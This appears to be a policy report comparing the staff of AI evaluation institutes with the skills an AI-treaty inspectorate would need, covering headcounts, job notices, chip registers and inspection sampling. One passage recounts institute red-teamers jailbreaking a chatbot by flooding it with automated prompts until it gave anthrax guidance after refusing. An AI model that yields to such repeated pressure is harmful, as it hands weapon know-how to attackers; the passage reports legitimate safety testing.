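# The expertise gap between AI evaluation staff and a treaty verification inspectorate

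## What treaty inspectors do and how that differs from testing AI models

Model evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. Several governments run institutes that do this, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Treaty verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement with other states. An inspectorate is the staff who do this, whether they visit sites or study satellite images at a desk. No AI treaty with an inspectorate exists, but researchers have drafted one, and some would build the inspectorate on the institutes that already test models. How well that would work depends on how much the two jobs have in common.

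### Two different questions

An evaluator typically asks: can this model help make a weapon? A treaty inspector would ask: are all this state's AI chips where it says they are, doing what it says? (AI chips are the processors that train and run large models. Data centers hold them by the thousand.)

To answer the evaluator's question, a team needs the model, tasks that bear on weapon-making, and people who can grade the answers. Much of the skill is in elicitation, or getting the model's best performance, because a low score may only reflect a poor test. The developer usually helps. Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The team produces scores, transcripts and a written judgment, which a developer can use to repair a safeguard and a government can use to decide how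 worried to be. France's evaluation institute advises its peers to settle first which decision a test will inform and for whom, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The inspector's question takes longer to answer, and no single test will settle it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) answers the nuclear version. A state gives the agency an itemized list of the nuclear material at each facility, including its type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors visit and collect their own data. Analysts gather news reports, scientific papers and information that other states choose to share. The agency then compares all these sources and, about once a year, reaches a conclusion about the state as a whole. To avoid detection,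 a government that files a false list has to make it consistent with both the inspectors' data and the outside sources.

Arms control treaties assume that the inspected state may be cheating and will cooperate only as far as the treaty obliges it to. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes the thirty American inspectors who lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, so neither government had to take the other's word for what was in the trucks.

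Treaty inspectors produce findings about a government, and other governments may respond by demanding more access, imposing sanctions or leaving the treaty. The hardest part of an inspector's job is establishing that a state has declared everything it should. An AI evaluator has access to the model being tested, but an inspector can count every chip in every building on a state's list and still be wrong about the country because a building was left off the list.

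### An example mandate

What inspectors need to know depends on what a treaty requires them to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually detailed draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that AI far more capable than people at every mental task could well lead to human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building it until that danger has passed, which might take decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist.

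Four duties from their draft serve as an example mandate for assessing an inspectorate's staff. Two units used here are the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, and FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Duty | Main terms in the draft |
|---|---|
| Declared data centers | Any linked or co-located set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must sit at a site that the state has declared and opened to monitoring |
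| Chip register | Each state files the location, type, quantity and available serial numbers of these chips within 120 days, updates the register at least every 90 days, and gives 14 days' notice before moving chips |
| Limit on large training runs | No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need a report in advance and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
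| Inspections on request | Any party may ask for one. Once the treaty's council approves, the host must give access within 24 hours. No country faces more than 20 a year |

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s running efficiently would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴, so a cluster too small to declare is also too slow to do much harm. A thousand H100s would reach the upper limit in about 12 days, and ten thousand in just over a day. An inspectorate could therefore verify every declared chip correctly but overlook one hall of ten thousand, which would be enough to break the central rule over a weekend.

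The limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much computation to train as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limited computation instead. This matters for staffing because an inspector's main task would be counting and tracing, with much less testing.

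Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, appoints the Director-General, sets the budget and approves inspections. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work through seven divisions: chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards, chip-use verification, research controls, information consolidation, technical reviews, administration and finance, and legal affairs and compliance. Model testing would presumably fall to technical reviews, where it would be used to show whether the treaty's thresholds need to change, but would not normally show whether a state had cheated.

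Council decisions need consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run independent verification efforts, built on their intelligence services, with full access to whatever the Technical Body learns. Much of the expertise would then be in national agencies. A wrong finding could do serious harm, because the Council could respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making the state give up hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending "protective actions", which range up to sabotage and military strikes.

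The full draft goes well beyond these four duties, with bans on some AI research and monitoring of chip factories. A milder agreement would need fewer skills. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path whose early stages are joint declarations, secure channels between officials, confidential yearly disclosures of data center locations and capacities, and advance notice of large training runs. Checking those requires analysts who can read a declaration skeptically, but hardly anyone who can inspect server hardware.

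### Three existing inspectorates

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material and technology to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges most of its members to accept these checks. The agency employs its own inspectors, who carry out roughly 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Scher and colleagues put the number of declared facilities at just over 700. The larger figure probably includes locations that hold only small amounts of material. Cameras, radiation sensors and more than 23,000 seals are used to monitor facilities between visits.

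The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) exists to detect nuclear test explosions. Its 1996 treaty is still not in force because several of the states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The organization already runs a worldwide monitoring system, planned at 337 facilities, that detects signs of explosions, but it cannot yet carry out real on-site inspections. For those, it would call on a roster of trained experts who otherwise work at their regular jobs in their home countries.

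The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones, as required by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors, about 100 international civil servants, also visit commercial chemical plants, which makes the OPCW the closest of the three to a body that would have to inspect privately owned data centers. The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory. Scher and colleagues borrowed the idea of inspections on request from this rule. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that members have tended not to use formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator.

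### Growing an agency out of the institutes, or starting afresh

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the clearest case for building on the institutes. It proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in steps. First, the institutes would run their first evaluations of leading models and develop their network. International summits would then agree on safeguards, and the new agency would start to monitor compliance. Trial audits and inspections of data centers would come last. Meanwhile, national regulators would gain experience by requiring companies to report how they use their largest data centers and later, perhaps, by inspecting chips for tampering. The plan is attractive because governments would not have to create an inspectorate from nothing. Those that already share what they learn from testing would take on harder tasks as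 trust and need grew.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has since changed its focus, though not obviously toward inspection. After a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 they met in Seoul around the completion of their first joint guidance, which covers how to set a test's objectives, choose benchmarks, elicit a model's abilities and keep logs. The guidance is useful to evaluators but would not help anyone find a hidden data center. The network also does not include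 China, one of the two countries that matter most for an AI treaty.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue for a purpose-built inspectorate. They drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In two-country treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases and used inspectors from an institution in 5 percent. Treaties with many members used institutional inspectors in 47 percent of cases. Institutional inspectors also relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often. From this they infer that a broad AI treaty needs its own neutral body, organized like the OPCW but centered on continuous monitoring, as the CTBTO is. They would also let unusual patterns in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

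These figures show what negotiators chose, not whether it worked. Even among the larger treaties, fewer than half have institutional inspectors. The argument is also mainly against two other options, handing AI to the IAEA or leaving verification to pairs of states, so it does not directly refute Belfield. One of its points even favors the institutes. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, as evaluators already do.

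The role of evaluation staff therefore depends largely on what the treaty limits. If states agreed to cap what models can do, evaluation staff would be central to the inspectorate. Under a cap on computation, as in the example mandate, they would fill one of seven divisions and help check training runs. A new organization could still hire from the institutes. Belfield disagrees with Andersson Sundén and colleagues more about which institution should be developed to do the work than about who could do it.

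### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Neither kind of agency is under negotiation. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account said AI should stay under human control. These principles don't commit either side to admitting inspectors.

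Britain is working on a broader text. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes for a deal in 2027 among the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will then chair (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The text, which Britain wants to call the Manchester Compact, would call for human ability to intervene, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Such checks sound closer to model evaluation than to verifying what a state has declared. The compact is still only a plan, and Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek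 account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

### The skills the example mandate calls for

Any list of skills is thus conditional on a treaty that nobody has yet agreed to negotiate. If states did adopt the four duties of the example mandate, the inspectorate would need people who can do the following:

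- read a data center's power supply, cooling and network layout well enough to judge how many chips it could hold and what they might be doing
- identify chips, examine them for tampering, and maintain seals, cameras and other monitoring equipment
- keep the accounts of a chip register and reconcile it with transfers, breakages and destroyed hardware
- read training code and usage logs, estimate the computation behind a training run, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matches
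- trace chips from factory to buyer through sales, shipping and customs records
- analyze satellite images, electricity data, informants' tips and intelligence that governments hand over
- interview engineers and officials, often through an interpreter and with the host state's representatives in the room
- test models, so that the treaty's thresholds keep up with what a given amount of computation can produce
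- draft the technical annexes and access rules that Scher and colleagues leave for later, and handle disputes over them
- protect the commercial and military secrets that inspectors will inevitably come across
- assemble a team that both sides accept and get it to a suspected site within a day

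## Who works at the AI evaluation institutes

The AI evaluation institutes employ more than machine-learning researchers, who could offer an inspectorate little beyond model testing. Most employees at UK AISI are not technical staff, and the technical staff include virologists and hackers. This mix may not help a treaty, because a virologist is no better than a machine-learning researcher at counting chips. Usable staffing figures exist for UK AISI, CAISSI, and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI law on the developers of large models.

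### Headcounts, budgets and pay

UK AISI is the largest of the three. In August 2025 it reported around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute's *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a total of roughly 100 employees, but the newspaper was probably counting only technical staff, since otherwise the institute would have shrunk by more than half in nine months. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announced the hiring of one of the institute's strategists, described two years of growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff".

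CAISI's size has to be inferred. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. That implies CAISI has at most about 80 people if the comparison uses UK AISI's total staff of 250, or about 30 if it uses only UK AISI's technical staff.

The EU AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the two units whose work is closest to an inspectorate's, which cover regulation and compliance and the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to these units in 2027, which would bring them to about 110, a little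 over half of the 200 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued they needed. The office has also grown more slowly than it planned, since in 2025 it had more than 125 staff and meant to recruit another 35 by the end of the year.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025; more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026 | Probably between 30 and 80 | More than 140 |
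| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a loan worth about $5 million a year | €46.5 million (2025 figure) |
| Advertised pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff | $121,785 to $197,200 for one research post | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |

Reports of the gap between British and American funding differ mainly because they include different sources of American money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISSI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer gave the UK "almost six times" the funding. Britain's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. That is nearly nine times the $10 million that Congress appropriated, which is close to the Associated Press figure. But CAISSI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the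 Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. Adding half of the loan brings this year's American funding to $15 million and the ratio to 5.9. Both reports are right, but the loan lasts only two years, so it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

The £360 million of government money that The New York Times reported for UK AISI is probably a total for several years, since it equals more than five years of spending at £66 million. In the same sentence, the newspaper wrote that CAISI would receive about $10 million this year, so the two figures probably cover different periods. The EU's €46.5 million may not be a yearly figure either, so it is safer to compare the EU office by its staff.

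Top pay in London and Washington is almost identical. The British ceiling, which does not apply to senior leaders, is £145,000, or about $195,000. CAISI's upper figure comes from *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), a job notice from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leading AI companies pay their technical staff several times as much, which makes recruitment harder for any public body.

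### Where the staff come from

Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist from Harvard, leads a team at UK AISI that tries to break through chatbots' safeguards. He chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The New York Times watched four experts from the team try to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When the model refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

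The institute's senior scientists came from similar places. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until recently, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISSI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on model alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. Transformer described CAISSI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The EU AI Office's safety unit hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. By autumn 2025, at least two people had moved the other way, from Brussels to London. The institutes evidently recruit from the same small group of people, so an inspectorate that hired from one of them would be competing with the others.

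Machine-learning specialists appear to dominate the research, but only about 36 percent of UK AISI's employees were technical, according to the August 2025 figures. The rest worked in policy, operations and strategy, and the institute describes them as coming from the prime minister's office, the national security community, start-ups and large companies. They know how to brief a minister or run a procurement, which an inspectorate would also need, but nothing suggests that many of them have examined a server or audited an inventory.

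The EU office has a different mix of staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in the parliamentary answer that most of the staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". The wording could refer to the whole office or only to its safety unit. The safety unit is more likely, since the office has well over 100 legal responsibilities and much of that work is not technical.

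CAISSI also borrows expertise from other agencies. It chairs a task force on AI and national security whose members include the National Security Agency, the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, and the National Institutes of Health, according to a March briefing by NIST (2026). This gives CAISSI access to expertise that its own few dozen employees lack, such as the Energy Department's in nuclear weapons and the National Security Agency's in signals intelligence. But the task force's purpose is to test models. Its members lend experts who can judge whether a chatbot's advice on weapons would work, and verifying a treaty would require different work from them.

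### What 27 job notices ask for

Job notices are a rough check on these impressions, because they show what expertise an institute is willing to pay for. The sample below has 27 notices with different titles, 20 from UK AISI and 7 from CAISSI, with apparent reposts merged. Eight of the UK AISI notices were on its job board in October 2026, and the others ran at various points in the year. Each notice counts once, under the main expertise the job requires. Attacking a model's safeguards counts as model testing, and breaking into computer networks counts as cyber.

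| Main skill | UK AISI | CAISSI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing and related AI research | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Chemistry and biology | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Cyber | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Hardware | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Model testing is the largest group but accounts for only 41 percent of the notices. In a typical notice from this group, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* sought people who had hands-on research experience with large language models, had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and wrote clean research code. Chemistry and biology is the second-largest group. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* and NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* are both for people whose main training would be in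 a laboratory science.

These groups overlap, though. Three of the eight chemistry and biology notices are for people who build software or work with AI models of biology. Moving them to the first row raises that row's count to 14 of 27, or just over half. So whether the institutes mostly want machine-learning people depends on how one classifies a scientist who tests protein models.

More important for a treaty, none of the 27 posts is mainly for a specialist in chips, servers, shipping records, satellite images or treaty law. A few come close. One British job title mentions forensics, but the post is on a team working on controls for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, so the evidence is presumably digital. According to NIST's notice, candidates for a cyber post at CAISSI had to already hold a top-level clearance because the work required immediate access to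 classified intelligence. NIST also sought someone for CAISSI's Frontier Assessment team who would test models and follow strategic competition and the spread of AI, including abroad. This is recognizably intelligence analysis, though of a country's AI abilities and not of its honesty. A post on CAISSI's Partnerships team comes closest to writing inspection rules, since NIST says it involved drafting and negotiating technical guidelines.

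Cyber skills may transfer better than the count implies. A UK AISI cyber job notice, as reposted on JobLeads, gave two examples of relevant backgrounds, a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, and a security researcher who can use reverse-engineering tools. People with these backgrounds are used to assuming that a system's owner has missed or hidden something. They would still have to learn to recognize an undeclared rack of chips.

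Job notices are limited evidence of who works at an institute, because they show whom it is trying to hire, and those people may have skills its current staff lack. One notice can fill several posts, and some are only "expressions of interest" with no particular vacancy. Several codings rest on little more than a title and a team name. Only one of the seven American notices has a firm date, in February 2026, although all seven use the center's earlier name and so predate its renaming in the second half of that year. Policy and legal posts are probably underrepresented, because the sample leans toward technical recruitment. Most importantly, intelligence officers often arrive on loan from their home agencies and nobody would advertise for them, so the zero for intelligence is much weaker evidence than the zero for hardware.

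### Intelligence officers and regulators

At least some of UK AISI's staff have come from the intelligence world. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until August 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The New York Times reported that the institute hires from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but did not report how many staff come from each. It also called the institute "a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers", but this seems to describe the institute's atmosphere rather than its employees' backgrounds, so it is weak evidence that the institute employs former weapons inspectors.

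Beaumont has since returned to GCHQ, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. His successor is Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and longtime government adviser on AI. The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, once worked in the Cabinet Office's Supply Chains Unit, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*. That is the most supply chain experience on record at the institutes, but one executive's earlier job does not amount to a team that can trace processors through several shell companies.

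UK AISI changed its director, chief technology officer and chief scientist within a few months. Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page listed Irving as its former chief scientist. The handovers look orderly, but an institute whose reputation rests partly on a few well-known scientists could lose some of that reputation when they leave.

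UK AISI's staff also have little practice at getting information from people who would rather not give it. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September the White House asked the leading American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned after 17 days. They want the institute to look beyond pre-release testing, and one of the "big bets" they suggest for it is research on verification, which they regard as underdeveloped. This is some evidence that verification is not yet an established strength at the institute.

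Accounts differ on how much UK AISI learns about training. The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train and build their top models. The institute says that working closely with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Perhaps developers discuss their safety methods with the institute but withhold the details of their training runs. If so, its staff may know how to train a large model from their previous jobs but have no recent experience of checking someone else's training records, which inspectors would need under a treaty that capped computation.

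The EU AI Office is the only one of the three institutes with real powers over unwilling companies. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the law against developers of general-purpose models. Virkkunen said beforehand that, from that month, companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. The office has a unit for regulation and compliance, which is work for lawyers and case handlers, and it runs separate channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it.

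This is the best counterexample to the idea that the institutes have only testers. Treaty inspectors also have to decide whether an answer is complete, keep informants safe and build cases that survive a challenge. But the office has held its powers for only four months, and it uses them on companies that want to keep selling in Europe. A company that refuses to cooperate can be fined under European law, whereas a state that refuses to cooperate with an inspectorate can only be reported to other states. The powers Virkkunen described cover information and models, and they give the office's staff no practice in inspecting a data center and checking its contents against a list.

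### CAISSI's leadership and its silence in 2026

Any plan that relies on CAISI has to account for its leadership turnover this past year. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in President Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. In November CAISI still had no permanent leader.

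In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press story in November described a looser arrangement, in which the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted in that story worried that the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being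 closer to the president might bring CAISSI more prominence and money.

For an international inspectorate, the critics' worry is the serious one, because an inspectorate's findings are useful only if states that dislike them still believe them. It would be hard to persuade China to accept the judgment of people whose director the White House can remove within a week. CAISI's official purposes make this harder still, since its focus areas in the March briefing include tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" and protecting American AI from adversaries. That work is proper for a national agency, but it is odd preparation for a neutral inspector.

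In practice, the halt to publication also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a team's methods are sound, and it removes the natural evidence for deciding which of its people to trust with harder work. The record since June is thin. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

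None of this shows that the staff have become less able. Transformer's sources said in July that CAISSI was testing models and doing research much as before, although the Associated Press reported that some staff had left. These problems also matter less for the separate American verification effort in the draft treaty, which would answer to the president anyway. CAISSI's staff could be useful there even if no other government would accept them as neutral.

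The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee took up in June, would write CAISSI's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. A broader draft would authorize $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July. Even with the larger sum, CAISSI would hire more people with the skills it already recruits for unless its mission also changed.

### Which of the mandate's skills the institutes have

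The table compares the skills that the example mandate requires with those the three institutes appear to have. "Present" means that at least one institute has a team that does this work now. "Partly present" means that some staff do related work or have done it before. "Absent" means that known teams, job notices and staff biographies give no good evidence of the skill, though someone at the institutes may still have it.

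| Skill | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a data center's capacity and use from its power, cooling and network | Absent | NIST and CAISSI are helping to write security standards for AI data centers, but these concern keeping intruders out |
| Identifying chips, checking them for tampering, maintaining seals and cameras | Absent | No hardware post among the 27 notices |
| Keeping and reconciling a chip register | Absent | No sign of inventory or audit staff |
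| Reading training code and logs, estimating computation, rerunning part of a job | Partly present | Many staff have trained models, but they have little access to developers' training records |
| Tracing chips through sales, shipping and customs records | Absent | One UK AISI executive has worked on supply chains in general |
| Analyzing satellite images, electricity data, tips and intelligence | Partly present | UK AISI has former intelligence staff, CAISSI follows foreign AI, and the EU office takes whistleblower reports; no sign of imagery analysts |
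| Interviewing engineers and officials who may be hiding something | Partly present | The EU office can demand answers from companies; the other two rely on cooperation |
| Testing models | Present | The main work of UK AISI and CAISSI |
| Drafting technical annexes and access rules, and handling disputes | Partly present | CAISSI writes technical guidelines and the EU office enforces a law, but neither negotiates treaties |
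| Protecting commercial and military secrets | Partly present | Staff handle unreleased models and some classified material, always on behalf of their own authorities |
| Getting a team that both sides accept to a site within a day | Absent | No institute has a field inspection team, and none represents both the United States and China |

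## Inspecting data centers, chips and usage logs

None of the institutes has a field inspection team. The easiest way to see who such a team would need is to imagine it inspecting a single site. Suppose a treaty with the example mandate's duties is in force, and inspectors arrive at a data center where the host state has declared 100,000 H100s. They have to establish that the chips are there and genuine, and that the operator has reported everything the chips have run. Nobody has carried out such an inspection. Nuclear practice suggests how some steps would go, and researchers have proposed others, chiefly Baker, Kulp and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

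### The building and its power supply

The team would start by checking the building for hidden halls. The IAEA calls this step design information verification. Its inspectors confirm that a new nuclear facility matches the design its government supplied, and they return periodically to check that it still does. Baker and colleagues propose doing the same for data centers, starting during construction, when hidden rooms are presumably easiest to spot.

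Inspectors would also compare the declared chips with the site's power supply and cooling. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, and the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling add a good deal more. If the substation could supply twice the declared load, the operator would need to explain why, though the reason might be innocent, because companies build for expansion. Inspectors could find a secret hall of 50,000 chips this way, but not a discrepancy of 1,000, because 1,000 H100s draw only 0.7 megawatts, or 1 percent of the total for the chips, and ordinary variation could easily hide that.

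This is a job for an electrical or mechanical engineer who has run data centers and knows how much spare capacity is normal. A model tester could do the arithmetic but would not know when to be suspicious of the answer.

Some of the work could happen remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video walkthroughs, in which a distant auditor directs the tour, as relatively established. They might save some travel between full inspections, but a treaty designed for hosts that may be cheating could hardly rely on them, because the host holds the camera.

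### Counting and authenticating the chips

At nuclear sites where all the material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, inspectors count every item and measure a few chosen at random, according to *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training module. A data center's hardware also consists of separate items, so inspectors could count the servers in every hall, then closely examine chips picked at random from the state's register.

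*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a close examination in three parts. Inspectors would first check that the chip's serial number is the one they asked for, which also shows that the owner has not resold it. They would then read a log of the chip's recent activity. Finally, they would look for signs that someone has tampered with the parts of the chip that keep the log. If the operator doesn't want foreign inspectors in the building, staff can remove the storage drives from the servers and send the rest to a neutral site.

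Usage logs are the most difficult part to inspect. Shavit's scheme needs special firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, to save occasional traces of whatever model the chip is training. Many chips already in use lack the security features this requires. Inspectors of today's hardware would therefore mostly check serial numbers and look for signs of tampering, and they would need other evidence of what the chips had done.

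The team would need server technicians, who can open a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars without damaging it, and chip-test engineers, who can tell a genuine processor from a relabeled one. It would also need someone with an auditor's patience to reconcile the results with the register.

### How many chips to check

How many chips the team examines depends on how large a shortfall it must be able to find, and how sure it wants to be of finding it. The usual approximation is

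n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

where n is the number of chips to check, N the number declared, D the number missing that inspectors must be able to detect, and β the chance they accept of overlooking the shortfall. A chip counts as missing if it is gone or if something else sits in its place.

Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of a random sample of n chips. The chance that all D of them stay out is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. Krieger and Burr report in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA also uses it as an approximation to the exact chance of drawing at least one defective item.

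In Geist's nuclear example, a power plant holds 100 fuel assemblies, each with an average of 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA wants to know if 75 kilograms are missing, which would take at least 15 assemblies. It accepts a 50 percent chance of detection for this low-enriched fuel, so the formula gives 4.5 and inspectors measure five assemblies. The IAEA requires a 90 percent chance for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a state could turn into a weapon much faster. Members of an AI treaty would have to choose their own value of β, judging partly by how much harm a violation could do and how soon.

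Suppose inspectors want a 95 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 of the data center's 100,000 chips are missing. Then β is 0.05 and β^(1/D) is about 0.99701, so inspectors need to check about 299 chips (n). A thousand is a reasonable value for D because that many H100s could reach the mandate's limit quickly. Detecting smaller shortfalls requires checking many more chips.

| Missing chips to detect, out of 100,000 | Chips to check for 95 percent confidence | Time the missing chips would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
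|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | Just over a day |
| 1,000 | 299 | About 12 days |
| 100 | 2,951 | About four months |
| 16 | 17,075 | About two years |

The last row corresponds to the mandate's threshold for declaring a cluster. Checking 17,000 chips to find 16 would be unreasonable, and inspectors could probably accept missing a cluster that slow on any one visit.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that is missing. About 300 checks will detect a 1 percent shortfall at any large site, but detecting a 0.1 percent shortfall, such as 1,000 chips missing from a million, would take almost 3,000. The formula covers only chips on the register and assumes that inspectors recognize every false chip they examine. If they recognized only half, they would need about 600 checks to detect a 1 percent shortfall with the same confidence.

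Inspecting a random sample of 299 H100s would take an estimated 50 person-days, or a working week for a team of ten. H100s usually come eight to a server, but a random sample of this size would be spread over about 295 servers, all of which inspectors would have to open. Assuming that inspectors work in pairs and that each chip takes half an hour, the sample requires 299 inspector-hours. The half hour includes finding the rack, waiting for the operator's technician to remove the server, reading the serial number, looking for tampering and writing it all down. The IAEA counts a person-day as one inspector having access to a facility for up to eight hours, and the estimate assumes that inspectors spend six of those hours examining chips. Halving or doubling the time per chip gives a range of 25 to 100 person-days. These figures exclude travel, report writing and the other steps of the inspection.

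These assumptions give a rate of six chips per person-day. Shavit assumed that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, or five a day over 200 working days. The two figures roughly agree, but neither comes from a trial, and timing inspections for an afternoon in a real data center would provide better evidence than both.

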